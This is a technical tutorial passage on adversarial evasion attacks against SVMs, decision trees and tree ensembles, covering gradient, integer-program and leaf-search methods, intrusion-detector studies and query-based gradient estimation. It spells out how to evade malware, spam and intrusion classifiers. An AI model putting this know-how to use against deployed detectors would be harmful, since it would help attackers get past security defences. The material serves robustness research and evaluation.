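The one-step rule can fail because it ignores the other classes. Suppose class 1 has the weights (3, 4) and offset −5 from before, and class 2 has the weights (6, 4) and offset −17. At (3, 2) their scores are 12 and 9. For each unit of distance, the rule lowers the score of class 1 by 5 and that of class 2 by 6.8, so the score of class 2 never exceeds that of class 1.

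The attacker should instead use DeepFool's rule for several classes, which works on the difference between the scores. The scores differ by 3 and the weights by (−3, 0), so moving the input an L2 distance of 1 is enough to make the scores equal. Both are 15 at (4, 2), and beyond that point class 2 has the higher score. The example is contrived, since an SVM trained to recognise one class and reject the rest should seldom have weights so similar to those of another class's SVM.

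### Following the gradient of a kernel SVM

In a kernel SVM, only the training points on or inside the margin have a nonzero weight. These are the support vectors. For the RBF kernel, also known as the Gaussian kernel, the gradient of the score is

∇g(*x*) = −2γ Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖*x* − *x*ᵢ‖²) (*x* − *x*ᵢ).

For the polynomial kernel, (*x*·*x*ᵢ + c)ᵖ, it is

∇g(*x*) = p Σ αᵢ yᵢ (*x*·*x*ᵢ + c)ᵖ⁻¹ *x*ᵢ.

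With p = 1, the second formula gives the fixed vector w of a linear SVM. With a higher p, the gradient depends on the input, but a support vector's contribution doesn't shrink with its distance from the input, as it would with the RBF kernel.

Biggio and colleagues use these gradients to lower the score of a malicious sample until the classifier accepts it as legitimate. Their attack minimises

F(*x*) = g(*x*) − (λ/n) Σ exp(−d(*x*, *x*ᵢ)/h).

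The sum covers n samples that the classifier labels legitimate, and d measures their distance from *x*. It is an estimate of how densely legitimate samples lie around *x*. The bandwidth h sets how far each sample's influence extends, and λ sets how much density counts against the score. The attack runs as follows:

1. Start at the original sample *x*⁰, and choose a step size t and a maximum distance from *x*⁰.
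2. Compute the gradient of F, which combines the gradient of the score with that of the density term, and scale it to length 1.
3. Move *x* a distance t in the opposite direction.
4. If *x* is now too far from *x*⁰, project it back to the edge of the permitted region. Apply any other limits, such as the valid range of pixel values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until F barely improves.

(The published stopping rule has a slip. It tests whether the new F minus the old F is below a small positive number, which is already true after the first successful step.)

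With λ = 0, this is close to PGD. The main difference is that PGD for an L∞ budget takes the sign of the gradient.

Plain descent can end in an empty, flat region that the SVM still labels malicious, because training does little to constrain the score where there are no training points. The density term counters this by pulling the sample towards real legitimate data, where the score is more likely to be negative. This makes the route less direct, so the attacker may have to change the sample more. The 2014 chapter by Biggio and colleagues adds that the term can also steer the attack away from empty regions that the SVM happens to label legitimate, which matters most when the permitted distance is small.

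Biggio and colleagues demonstrated the attack by altering an image of a 3 so that a linear SVM would classify it as a 7. They trained the SVM on 100 randomly chosen digits and ran the attack for 500 steps, each changing the image's total brightness by 10 levels on a 0–255 scale. With λ = 0, the score dropped quickly and the SVM reliably misclassified the image, although it looked only faintly like a 7. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly, and the final image looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7.

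This illustration uses a single digit and gives no success rate. It also doesn't test whether the density term is needed, because the gradient of a linear SVM is the same everywhere, so plain gradient descent cannot get stuck in a flat region. The term did help against RBF SVMs in the experiment on PDF malware.

### How a narrow kernel misleads the attack

A larger γ parameter makes the RBF kernel narrower. At a squared distance of 50, the factor exp(−γ‖*x* − *x*ᵢ‖²) is about 0.14 for γ = 0.04 but about 10⁻¹¹ for γ = 0.5. Such distances are realistic for MNIST. In one of Han and Rubinstein's models, about 62% of the support vectors for the digit 3 had a support vector for the digit 4 within a distance of 8.9, or about 80 when squared.

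Biggio and colleagues scale every gradient to length 1, so a small gradient would not in itself shorten their steps. The gradient's direction is the larger problem, because support vectors of the sample's own class are usually closer to the sample than those of the other class. With a narrow kernel, these closer support vectors determine almost the whole gradient. Descent then makes the sample less like its own class without making it more like the other one.

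An SVM with one feature is enough to show this. Suppose it has a positive support vector at 0 and a negative one at 3, with equal weights and no offset, so that

g(x) = exp(−γx²) − exp(−γ(x − 3)²).

The boundary is at 1.5. The attacker starts at −0.5, where the label is positive, and needs to move right.

With γ = 0.05, the gradient at −0.5 is about −0.14, so descent moves right and eventually crosses the boundary. With γ = 1, the gradient is about +0.78, nearly all of it from the positive support vector, so descent moves left. The score keeps falling towards zero but never becomes negative, so the attack fails however many steps it takes. The direction reverses at γ ≈ 0.16. Han and Rubinstein give a general formula for this switching point when there are two support vectors.

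The density term can make the attack work here. If the negative support vector is the only legitimate sample, d is squared distance, and h and λ are both 10, the term adds about −2.1 to the gradient at −0.5. This outweighs the +0.78, so descent moves right. It works because the attacker chooses the bandwidth and can make it much wider than the SVM's kernel.

Su and Li (2022), in *An Efficient Method for Sample Adversarial Perturbations against Nonlinear Support Vector Machines*, avoid descent altogether. They look for the smallest L2 perturbation r that takes a positive score to −ε, where ε is now a tiny safety margin. At the solution, r must satisfy

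2r + μ∇g(*x* + r) = 0 and g(*x* + r) = −ε, with μ > 0.

The first condition requires r to point directly against the gradient at the altered point, not at the original. A standard equation solver searches for r and the number μ together. For a linear SVM, the gradient is always w and the equations give the exact formula. In the one-feature example, the gradient near 1.5 has the correct sign even when γ = 1, so the misleading gradient at the original point doesn't rule out the right answer.

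For a nonlinear kernel, the equations can have several solutions, and the solver may not find the closest one. With a suitable ε, Su and Li fooled linear, RBF and polynomial SVMs on all 366 test images of the digits 0 and 1. For the RBF kernel, they also found solutions at six values of γ from 0.00001 to 0.09, but they showed these for only two digits and didn't try a kernel as narrow as one with γ = 0.5.

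They also prove that a misclassified point always exists, because the attacker can replace the sample with a training point from the other class that the SVM classifies correctly. The proof therefore doesn't show how small the perturbation can be.

### The Han and Rubinstein experiments

Han and Rubinstein measured how often plain gradient descent succeeds as γ changes. They used pairs of digits from MNIST and from USPS, a collection of 16 by 16 pixel digits scanned from envelopes. They also used Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails described by 57 features. An attack counted as successful if the SVM misclassified the sample within 30 steps. They argue that more steps would make the changes obvious to a person.

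| Change of label | γ of the wider kernel | Success rate | γ of the narrower kernel | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 to 2 | 0.05 | 100% | 0.5 | 1.5% |
| MNIST, 3 to 4 | 0.01 | 100% | 0.5 | 5.3% |
| USPS, 0 to 1 | 0.001 | 100% | 0.1 | 3.6% |
| USPS, 6 to 7 | 0.01 | 92.9% | 0.06 | 8.2% |
| Spambase, spam to legitimate | 0.2 | 41.8% | 100 | 13.3% |

The narrower kernels lost almost no accuracy on unaltered inputs. The largest drop in the table is on MNIST's 1s and 2s, from 99.5% to 98.6%, and accuracy rose slightly on three of the other four tasks.

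The paper describes a "phase transition", a sudden drop in success at a threshold value of γ. This description seems fair for turning a 1 into a 2, where success fell from 90.1% at γ = 0.1 to 36.3% at γ = 0.125. The decline is more gradual elsewhere. On Spambase, the success rate for turning legitimate mail into spam fell from 61.7% to 9.9% as γ increased five-hundredfold.

The high success rates for wide kernels also depended on loose limits on how much the image could change. When Han and Rubinstein capped the L1 change at 39.2 and the change to any pixel at 0.3, the success rate for turning a 3 into a 4 at γ = 0.01 dropped from 100% to 34.5%. That L1 cap is still twice the one Biggio and colleagues used.

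Han and Rubinstein propose a way to predict vulnerability without running an attack. For each support vector of one class, they find the nearest support vector of the other and check whether it lies within 2/√γ. At that distance the kernel factor is e⁻⁴, or about 0.02, so this is roughly a test of whether the other class still has any influence.

The share of support vectors that pass the test closely tracks the success rate for turning a 1 into a 2, but not in every case. On USPS, 98.3% of the support vectors for the digit 1 passed at γ = 0.06, yet only 8% of attempts to turn a 1 into a 0 succeeded.

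### Did the failed attacks show robustness?

On all ten MNIST digits, plain descent lowers the score of the leading class, f₁, and ignores the runner-up, f₂. It succeeded on about 92% of samples at γ = 0.05 and about 24% at γ = 0.5. Han and Rubinstein then tried descending on the quotient f₁/f₂. If both scores are positive, each step moves in the direction

−∇f₁ + (f₁/f₂)∇f₂,

which lowers the leading score and raises its rival. The rival's gradient counts for more when the rival is far behind: at scores of 2 and 1, it counts double.

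This gradient-quotient attack succeeded on every sample tested against five MNIST models with γ = 0.5. The average L1 change was about 18, slightly less than the 19 to 21 that the same attack needed against linear SVMs. The narrow kernel had therefore offered no real protection. Adversarial samples existed close to the original samples, but plain gradient descent moved in the wrong direction to find them, which is a case of gradient masking.

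The quotient also has a drawback when the runner-up's score, f₂, is negative, because the step then raises the correct class's score as well as the runner-up's. Han and Rubinstein found that f₂ was always negative in their USPS model. On that model, the new attack succeeded on 71.2% of samples, compared with 38.2% for plain descent.

The same problem made it hard to turn other digits into a 0. The researchers got around this by turning the digit into a 6 first and then into a 0, which doubled the overall success rate. Against an RBF network, a related model, the quotient did slightly worse than plain descent (74.1% versus 79.9%).

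The quotient doesn't work with two classes, because f₂ is then −f₁ and the quotient is always −1. The low success rates in the table above are all for two classes, so they don't show whether those SVMs were robust. Han and Rubinstein say they are not suggesting that a larger γ makes a model robust.

Some evidence suggests that narrow kernels make SVMs more robust. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) compared two RBF SVMs on a two-class MNIST task and reported a robustness of 0.32 for the narrower kernel and 0.16 for the wider one. But such measurements depend on how well the attacker searches for adversarial samples, and a search that gets stuck makes a model look more robust than it is.

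*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that leaves the same doubt. It used PGD and APGD to attack SVMs and related models. To check for gradient masking, it also used SPSA, which estimates the gradient by making small random changes to the input in opposite directions and comparing the model's outputs. The table gives the accuracy of the study's Gaussian SVMs on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters).

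| L∞ budget | FashionMNIST, PGD | FashionMNIST, SPSA | KMNIST, PGD | KMNIST, SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 89.6% | 93.1% | 93.1% |
| 8/255 | 50.7% | 77.3% | 83.0% | 90.1% |
| 20/255 | 8.3% | 50.2% | 49.5% | 83.4% |

Yadav and colleagues see no sign of gradient masking in these SVMs, because PGD did more damage than SPSA. Comparing the two attacks can expose a gradient that is broken or too noisy to use, but it is much less likely to detect the failure Han and Rubinstein describe, in which the gradient is accurate but leads the wrong way. In the one-feature example with γ = 1, an attacker using small trial changes around −0.5 would also move left.

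Yadav and colleagues cite Han and Rubinstein's paper for the finding that narrower kernels increase robustness, but they don't mention or try its quotient attack. They acknowledge that attacks designed for neural networks might overestimate the robustness of kernel models, though they think this unlikely because the loss should be smooth. But a smooth loss can still lead an attack in the wrong direction, as in the one-feature example, so their accuracy figures are best read as upper limits.

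A separate test of kernel width used kernel ridge regression, which computes its scores in the same form as an SVM but minimises squared error in training. With a Laplacian kernel, which decays with distance rather than squared distance, narrower kernels generally kept more accuracy under strong PGD attacks, though sometimes with lower accuracy on unaltered images. With the Gaussian kernel, the effect of width was less regular and varied between datasets.

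For some inputs, verification tools can prove that no adversarial sample exists within a given perturbation budget, which a failed attack cannot do. Such tools are described in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (2019) and *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (Liu, Gu and Qin, 2023).

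## How are decision trees and tree ensembles attacked without a gradient?

A decision tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives an attacker no direction to follow. But anyone who can inspect the tree can read its thresholds and calculate which changes to the input would change its label. The calculation is quick for a single tree. It can be extremely slow for an ensemble, so attackers often settle for a sample that is close to the original but not the closest possible.

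### A tree as a set of boxes

The path from the root to a leaf is a list of conditions, each limiting one feature. Together they define a box, with an interval for every feature the path tests and no limit on the others. The boxes of one tree fill the input space without overlapping.

Suppose a tree's root tests whether x₁ is below 0.5. If it is, a second test gives label A when x₂ is below 0.9 and label B otherwise. If x₁ is 0.5 or more, the label is B without a second test.

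| Leaf | x₁ | x₂ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then left | below 0.5 | below 0.9 | A |
| Left, then right | below 0.5 | 0.9 or more | B |
| Right | 0.5 or more | any value | B |

The input (0.45, 0.2) lies in the first box. Moving either feature by 0.01 leaves it there, so an attacker who estimates the gradient from small trial changes gets zero as well.

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, show how badly this can distort a security test. They attacked ensembles trained with XGBoost, a popular program for tree ensembles, using two methods that use only the model's scores. ZOO estimates the gradient from small trial changes, while Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that raise the loss. They averaged accuracy over perturbation budgets from zero to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. On a set of phishing web addresses, the average was 0.981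 without an attack, 0.980 under ZOO and 0.362 under Square Attack.

Raising the number of ZOO steps from 20 to 200 made no difference. The figures come from single runs on 300 samples, but the gap is far too large to be noise. This is gradient masking caused by the structure of the trees, without any deliberate defence.

### Searching the leaves of one tree

Papernot and colleagues published what they believed to be the first attack designed for decision trees. It works as follows:

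1. Find the leaf that the sample reaches.
2. Go up to the parent node and look under its other branch for a leaf with a different class.
3. If there is none, go up another level and look again.
4. Change the sample so that it meets the conditions on the path to the new leaf.

(The published pseudocode changes the sample only after the loop that waits for its label to change. As printed, that loop would never finish normally.)

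In the example, the search starts at the leaf for A, goes up to the test on x₂ and finds a B leaf on the other side. It then raises x₂ from 0.2 to 0.9, a change of 0.7. But raising x₁ by 0.05, from 0.45 to 0.5, would also have given label B. The search missed this smaller change because it looks for a leaf that is close in the tree rather than in the input space, and the second B leaf is on the other side of the root.

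Papernot and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm does not minimise the perturbation. On MNIST the changes were still small, with an average L1 norm of 1.05%, compared with 11.5% for the attacks they used on other models. These are probably percentages of the largest possible change, in which case 1.05% amounts to switching about eight pixels from black to white. The tree's thresholds determine the size of the change, so the attacker cannot adjust it.

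The notebook *ART decision tree classifier attack* demonstrates a version of this attack from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library. This version changes only the features that fail a condition on the new path, and by default moves them 0.001 past the threshold. It can also search for a particular wrong label, which may require a larger change.

Finding the smallest perturbation takes only a little more work. If a box allows feature j to range from lⱼ to uⱼ, the change needed to bring xⱼ into the box is

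gⱼ = max(lⱼ − xⱼ, xⱼ − uⱼ, 0).

The distance to the box is the norm of the vector of gⱼ values. In the example, the changes needed are (0, 0.7) for one B box and (0.05, 0) for the other. The attacker calculates this distance for every leaf with a different label and chooses the closest. If a value equal to a threshold falls on the wrong side, the attacker has to go slightly past that threshold.

A tree of depth 10 has at most 1,024 leaves, and the path to each leaf tests at most ten features, so an attacker can check every leaf very quickly. For a small tree, an attacker can even list every way of fooling it. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which perturbations listed this way for an optimal sparse tree were tested on other trees that were nearly as good. Trees whose predictions differed more from the optimal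 tree's tended to resist more of the perturbations.

### Why ensembles are harder

Most practical systems combine many trees. A random forest trains its trees on different random samples of the data and averages their outputs. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, training each to correct the errors of the ensemble so far, and sums their outputs.

Three trees with one split each are enough to show the difficulty. Each votes −1 below its threshold and +1 otherwise. The first tests x₁ at 0.5, the second tests x₂ at 0.4, and the third tests x₁ at 0.6. The label is the sign of the total:

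| | x₁ below 0.5 | x₁ from 0.5 to 0.6 | x₁ at 0.6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ below 0.4 | −3 | −1 | +1 |
| x₂ at 0.4 or more | −1 | +1 | +3 |

The input (0.45, 0.35) has a total of −3. Flipping any single vote gives −1, which leaves the label unchanged, so the attacker has to find a combination of votes to flip.

The best combination depends on the norm. Raising x₁ to 0.6 flips two votes and changes only one feature, by 0.15, so it is the best attack under L0. Raising x₁ to 0.5 and x₂ to 0.4 also flips two votes but changes two features by 0.05 each, so it is the best attack under L∞, L1 and L2.

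The first tree cannot vote −1 while the third votes +1, because x₁ would have to be both below 0.5 and at least 0.6. This rules out two of the eight combinations of votes, leaving the six boxes in the table. An ensemble of 1,000 trees with 16 leaves each has 16¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of leaves. Most are contradictory, but far too many remain to check one by one.

### Why no fast method works for every ensemble

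Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) prove in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that even deciding whether any input gets a positive score from a tree ensemble is NP-complete. Checking a proposed input is quick, but a method that always found such an input quickly, when one exists, would also give fast solutions to a large class of other problems for which none are known.

The proof starts from one of these problems, 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three conditions with "or", such as "v₀ is true, or v₁ is false, or v₂ is true". Solving 3-SAT means deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

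To turn the formula into an ensemble, the proof uses one feature per variable and treats a value above 0.5 as true. Each clause becomes a tree that tests its three variables in turn. Only one path makes the clause false. For the clause above, it is the path where v₀ is false, v₁ is true and v₂ is false. With m clauses, the leaf at the end of that path has the value −m, and every other leaf has the value 1.

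An input that satisfies every clause scores m. If a clause is false, its tree contributes −m and the other m − 1 trees contribute at most 1 each, so the total is at most −1. The score is therefore positive exactly when the input satisfies the formula. An attack that could always quickly find an input with a positive score, however far from the original, would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The proof concerns the worst case, and Kantchelian and colleagues point out that ensembles trained on real data may be much easier to attack. Single trees and ensembles of one-split trees are easy to attack even in the worst case, and Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020) cite fast exact algorithms for both in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*.

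One-split trees are easy to attack under an L∞ budget because each tree depends on only one feature. The attacker can find the best value of each feature separately and add up the results. In the three-tree example with a budget of 0.05, the best value of x₁ is 0.5, where its two trees add up to 0. The best value of x₂ is 0.4, where its tree outputs +1. The total is +1, so the attack succeeds. This method doesn't work for deeper trees, where the effect of changing one feature depends on the values of others.

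### The exact attack as an integer program

Kantchelian and colleagues find the closest adversarial sample by writing the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, which general-purpose software can solve. Such a program minimises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear equations and inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers.

The program has a variable for each threshold test, equal to 1 if the tested feature of the altered sample is below the threshold and 0 otherwise. Trees that contain the same test share its variable. The program also has a variable for each leaf, equal to 1 if the sample reaches that leaf. For the L∞ norm, another variable, b, represents the largest change to any feature.

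The constraints ensure that these values describe a possible input. For example, any input with x₁ below 0.5 also has x₁ below 0.6, so the variable for the first test must not exceed the variable for the second.

Other constraints link the tests to the leaves. In the two-test tree from earlier, let p stand for "x₁ is below 0.5" and q for "x₂ is below 0.9", and let r, s and t be the three leaves in the order of the table. The constraints are

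r + s + t = 1, r + s = p, and r ≤ q ≤ 1 − s.

The sample reaches exactly one leaf, and that leaf is one of the left leaves if and only if x₁ is below 0.5. The last constraint is looser because a sample that goes right at the root never reaches the second test, so q can be 0 or 1. Once the test variables are 0 or 1, these constraints force the leaf variables to be 0 or 1 as well, so the solver doesn't have to restrict them to whole numbers, which saves time.

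A final constraint requires the leaf values to add up to a score on the other side of the decision boundary. The objective is to change the input as little as possible. The smallest change that puts a feature in a new interval moves it to that interval's nearest edge, so each interval has a fixed minimum change, which the program can express through the test variables.

For the three-tree ensemble, let p₁, p₂ and q stand for "x₁ is below 0.5", "x₁ is below 0.6" and "x₂ is below 0.4". (This q is separate from the one in the previous example.) Each tree's vote is 1 minus twice its variable, so the label changes if

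3 − 2(p₁ + p₂ + q) > 0, with p₁ ≤ p₂.

Three combinations satisfy both conditions, one for each positive box in the table. The number of changed features is (1 − p₁) + (1 − q). Its minimum is 1, when q = 1 and the other two variables are 0, which means raising x₁ to 0.6. For L∞, the program minimises b subject to

0.15 − 0.05p₁ − 0.1p₂ ≤ b and 0.05 − 0.05q ≤ b.

The best solution is p₂ = 1 with the others 0, which gives b = 0.05 and the input (0.5, 0.4).

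Solvers usually solve such programs by branch and bound. They first allow the whole-number variables to take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on the distance. They then fix one variable at 0 in one branch and 1 in another, and discard any branch whose lower bound is greater than the smallest distance found so far. When no branches are left, the best solution found is optimal to within the solver's numerical tolerance.

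The program can also include constraints that real data must satisfy. For example, if a group of yes-or-no features encodes a category, such as a network protocol, one more equation ensures that exactly one of them is "yes". For L0, the attacker can weight changes to each feature differently, much as Lowd and Meek did for words in spam.

Kantchelian and colleagues trained two ensembles to distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s: a boosted model with 1,000 trees of depth 4, and a random forest with 80 trees up to 22 levels deep. Both misclassified at most 0.25% of the test images. The researchers then computed the smallest adversarial perturbations for 100 images that all the models in the study classified correctly. They described the L1 and L2 changes needed to fool the ensembles as negligible.

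For a boosted model of the same size on the same task, Zhang and colleagues report that the optimal perturbation had an average L1 norm of 0.57, a little more than half the difference between a black pixel and a white one. The solver took about 2.5 seconds per image for L1 and 29 seconds for L∞. For a model that classifies all ten digits, it took more than six minutes per image for L∞.

### Symbolic prediction

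Kantchelian and colleagues also developed a faster, approximate attack for the L0 norm. It repeatedly changes the single feature that moves the score furthest towards the other label, and stops when the label flips.

Finding the best change is the slow part. A feature affects the model's output only through which thresholds it is above or below, so the attacker needs to try just one value in each interval between thresholds. But the boosted model above has up to 15 tests in each of its 1,000 trees, or 15,000 thresholds in all. Running every trial value through every tree would take around 60 million tests for each change the attacker makes.

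Symbolic prediction avoids this by sending down each tree a sample that matches the current one except in at most one feature, which may take any value. At each test, the algorithm follows every branch that such a sample could take and abandons any branch that would require changing two features. At each leaf it reached, it records which feature must change, the interval its value must move to, and the effect on that tree's output. It then adds up the effects across the trees.

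From (0.45, 0.35), the three-tree ensemble gives these records:

- Tree 1: x₁ at 0.5 or more, +2.
- Tree 2: x₂ at 0.4 or more, +2.
- Tree 3: x₁ at 0.6 or more, +2.

The two changes to x₁ overlap from 0.6 upwards, where together they raise the score by 4, from −3 to +1, so a single change to x₁ is enough.

By the paper's formulas, ignoring constant factors, this reduces the 60 million steps for the boosted model to roughly 200,000. The formulas give a reduction by a factor of at most about the number of trees, although the paper calls the improvement exponential. The reduction is still large enough that Kantchelian and colleagues could craft more than 11 million samples while training a hardened model.

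The attack is greedy, so it doesn't always change the fewest features possible. It can also miss a favourable leaf that requires two features to change together, because neither change helps alone.

### The leaf-tuple attack

Zhang and colleagues work in the opposite direction. They start with a sample that the ensemble already misclassifies and move it towards the original. Their attack represents a sample by its leaf tuple, the list of leaves it reaches, one per tree. The boxes of these leaves overlap in a smaller box where the ensemble's output is constant. The attack runs as follows:

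1. Choose a random misclassified point and move it towards the original by binary search, keeping the wrong label.
2. Find its leaf tuple and the point in the corresponding box that is nearest to the original.
3. List the tuples that differ from the current one in a single tree and still describe a possible input.
4. Keep those that give the wrong label, and move to the one nearest to the original.
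5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no such move reduces the distance.

The third step can skip most of the trees. The algorithm tries new leaves only in trees whose leaf box has an edge at the current nearest point, because only those trees can stop the sample from moving closer to the original. On MNIST it examined an average of 368 neighbouring tuples per round. Zhang and colleagues estimate that examining them takes about as much computation as running the model once, whereas a label-only attack usually needs hundreds of runs per round.

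In the three-tree example, suppose the attack starts at (0.7, 0.45), where all three trees vote +1. The nearest point in that box to (0.45, 0.35) is (0.6, 0.4), at an L∞ distance of 0.15. Changing the third tree's leaf allows x₁ to fall to 0.5, which gives the best possible answer, (0.5, 0.4).

A different start can lead to a worse result. From (0.7, 0.3), the nearest point in the box is (0.6, 0.35), again at a distance of 0.15. Changing the second tree's vote doesn't reduce the distance, and changing the third tree's vote restores the correct label. The attack would have to change both votes at once to reach (0.5, 0.4), so it stops. To reduce this risk, Zhang and colleagues start from 20 random points. When the attack gets stuck, they also make small random changes to some of the features and continue if one of these changes produces a better sample.

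The leaf-tuple attack changes one leaf at a time, as a compromise between speed and perturbation size. It took about 0.1 seconds per MNIST digit and found perturbations with an average L2 norm of 0.108. A simpler version that moves one feature at a time took 0.07 seconds, but its perturbations averaged 0.229. Trying every leaf of every tree reduced the average to 0.081 but took 2.4 seconds.

The table shows the average L∞ distance of the samples found by several attacks on boosted trees, with the time per sample in brackets. HIGGS is a collection of particle-physics measurements with 28 features. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump use only the model's output labels, while Cube makes random changes and keeps those that improve the score.

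| Attack | MNIST, 2s and 6s | FashionMNIST | HIGGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0.480 (2.7 s) | 0.155 (4.4 s) | 0.009 (0.5 s) |
| HopSkipJump | 0.277 (1.2 s) | 0.065 (1.8 s) | 0.012 (0.2 s) |
| Cube | 0.143 (2.4 s) | 0.038 (5.5 s) | 0.005 (0.9 s) |
| Leaf-tuple | 0.097 (0.2 s) | 0.028 (0.4 s) | 0.004 (0.04 s) |
| Integer program | 0.065 (29 s) | 0.013 (15 min) | 0.004 (52 min) |

The label-only attacks do poorly on tree ensembles because they take small steps along the decision boundary, which is shaped like a staircase. Reaching a corner closer to the original input may require first moving farther from that input, which these attacks avoid. The leaf-tuple attack can jump directly to the closer corner because, in trees with several splits, a change of leaf can change several features at once.

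Zhang and colleagues also tested an attack that searches only boxes containing training examples. On FashionMNIST, its average distance was 0.607, more than 20 times that of the leaf-tuple attack. This suggests that the nearest misclassified boxes usually contain no training images.

On FashionMNIST, the leaf-tuple attack was about 2,500 times faster than the integer program for L∞ but only about 120 times faster for L2, because the integer program's solver was much faster for L2. The leaf-tuple attack is also less accurate on images. Its average L∞ distance on FashionMNIST was about twice the optimum, so a test that relied on it would make the model look about twice as robust as it is. On random forests its results were much closer to optimal, within 7% of the optimum for L2 and 17% for L∞ on all nine datasets tested.

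### Attacking the same ensemble thousands of times

Testing a model or training it on adversarial samples can require thousands of attacks on the same ensemble. The attacks described so far start from scratch for every sample. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, noticed that successful attacks tend to change the same few features. For each of two datasets, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of 10,000 adversarial samples.

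Their method therefore attacks a first batch of samples in full and counts how often each feature changes. For later samples, it varies only the features that changed most often. With the other features fixed, many branches become unreachable. If a tree tests whether a person is under 50 and the sample's age stays at 55, the attacker can delete the test and everything on the "under 50" side. The attack then runs on these smaller trees.

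Any adversarial sample found this way also fools the full ensemble, because it never reaches a deleted branch. If the attack finds nothing, an adversarial sample may still exist that changes one of the fixed features. In their "mixed" version, Cascioli and colleagues run the full attack in that case, so the method finds an adversarial sample whenever the full attack would, although it may not be the closest one.

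To decide how many features to allow, they start with the most frequently changed 5% and test the choice on batches of 100 samples. If the smaller trees miss too many adversarial samples, they expand the set in stages up to 40%. The statistical test is designed to keep the share of missed samples below 25% with 90% confidence. The smaller trees missed 6.4% of samples on average and 11.8% at most, and used an average of 19% of the features.

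They applied the method to the integer program and to Veritas, a faster heuristic search that combines compatible leaves from different trees. Within a fixed budget, Veritas searches for the most confident wrong answer instead of the nearest one. The table gives the time for 10,000 searches on MNIST and the speed-up from each version of the method. The task was to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9.

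| Attack and model | Full attack | Smaller trees only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer program, boosted trees | 20 min | 6.3 times faster | 5.5 times faster |
| Integer program, random forest | 2.7 h | 9.8 times faster | 5.8 times faster |
| Veritas, boosted trees | 1.1 min | 2.3 times faster | 1.9 times faster |
| Veritas, random forest | 3.7 min | 2.9 times faster | 2.7 times faster |

The largest speed-up across all ten datasets was 36 times, without the full attack as a fallback. The mixed version, which included the fallback, was at most about seven times faster, and in two cases it saved no time. Random forests benefited less consistently because the attack on the smaller trees failed or timed out more often, so the full attack had to follow in 22% of cases, compared with 8% for boosted trees.

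### Recent attacks on intrusion detectors

Several studies from 2026 attack tree ensembles that detect malicious network traffic. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, points out that simple score-based attacks that move each feature up or down by the full budget can miss a narrow interval between two thresholds, even if the model gives the wrong label only there.

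Zaro's attack collects the thresholds that lie within the budget and tries values just below and just above them, up to 24 per feature. It keeps the value with the lowest attack score, moves on to the next feature, and goes through all the features three times. This resembles the search behind symbolic prediction, but Zaro's attack limits the size of each change instead of the number of features changed.

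Even when the attack could roughly double a typical feature, a random forest and an XGBoost model each still detected 99.7% of malicious connections. The attack changed one feature at a time, so it could have missed changes that work only in combination. Zaro therefore also solved the integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues within the same limits, which confirmed that the ensembles were robust to changes of that size.

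The attacker could change only the 42 of 82 features that described the attacker's own traffic and could not alter the server's responses.

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a less restricted attack that can change every feature. It compares the attack with random noise of the same size to check that success depends on choosing the right direction. On N-BaIoT, a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices, an XGBoost model made mistakes on 64.7% of the attacked samples at the largest budget, compared with 26.1% for random noise. On CIC-IDS2017, which Zaro used in a corrected form, the gap between attack and noise reached 38.5 percentage points.

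The freedom to change every feature probably explains part of the difference from Zaro's results. However, the budgets are not directly comparable because the two studies scale the features differently. The less restricted attack also produces feature values that may be impossible in real traffic.

A larger change doesn't always do more damage to a tree ensemble. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) measured an XGBoost detector's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The score fell sharply at a perturbation budget of 0.20 but partly recovered at 0.40. The paper attributes the recovery to the altered samples crossing further thresholds, some of which pushed the detector's output back towards the correct label. An attacker can make a linear model more confident in the wrong answer by moving the sample further in the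 same direction, as Biggio and colleagues advised. Doing this against trees can undo the attack, so the attacker has to check the label again after crossing each threshold.

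## How can a model be attacked through its outputs alone?

An attacker who cannot inspect a model can still craft adversarial samples by sending it inputs and studying the scores or labels it returns. These attacks nearly always succeed against undefended image classifiers, but they require anywhere from a handful to several million queries per image.

### Estimating the gradient one pixel at a time

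To find out how the loss depends on pixel *i*, the attacker raises that pixel by a small amount h, then lowers it by h, and compares the results:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ (L(*x* + h*e*ᵢ) − L(*x* − h*e*ᵢ)) / 2h,

where *e*ᵢ is a change of 1 in pixel *i* alone. This is a finite difference. It takes two queries per pixel, so one gradient for a 784-pixel MNIST digit takes 1,568 queries, and a 40-step PGD attack takes 62,720. An image for Inception v3 contains 268,203 numbers, so a single gradient takes 536,406 queries.

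A linear SVM takes far fewer queries to attack than a neural network. If the service returns the raw score, the attacker can recover every weight and the offset with 785 queries, one for the original digit and one for each pixel. The attacker can then run white-box attacks on all other digits. A network's gradient changes as the image changes, so the attacker has to estimate it with new queries at every step.

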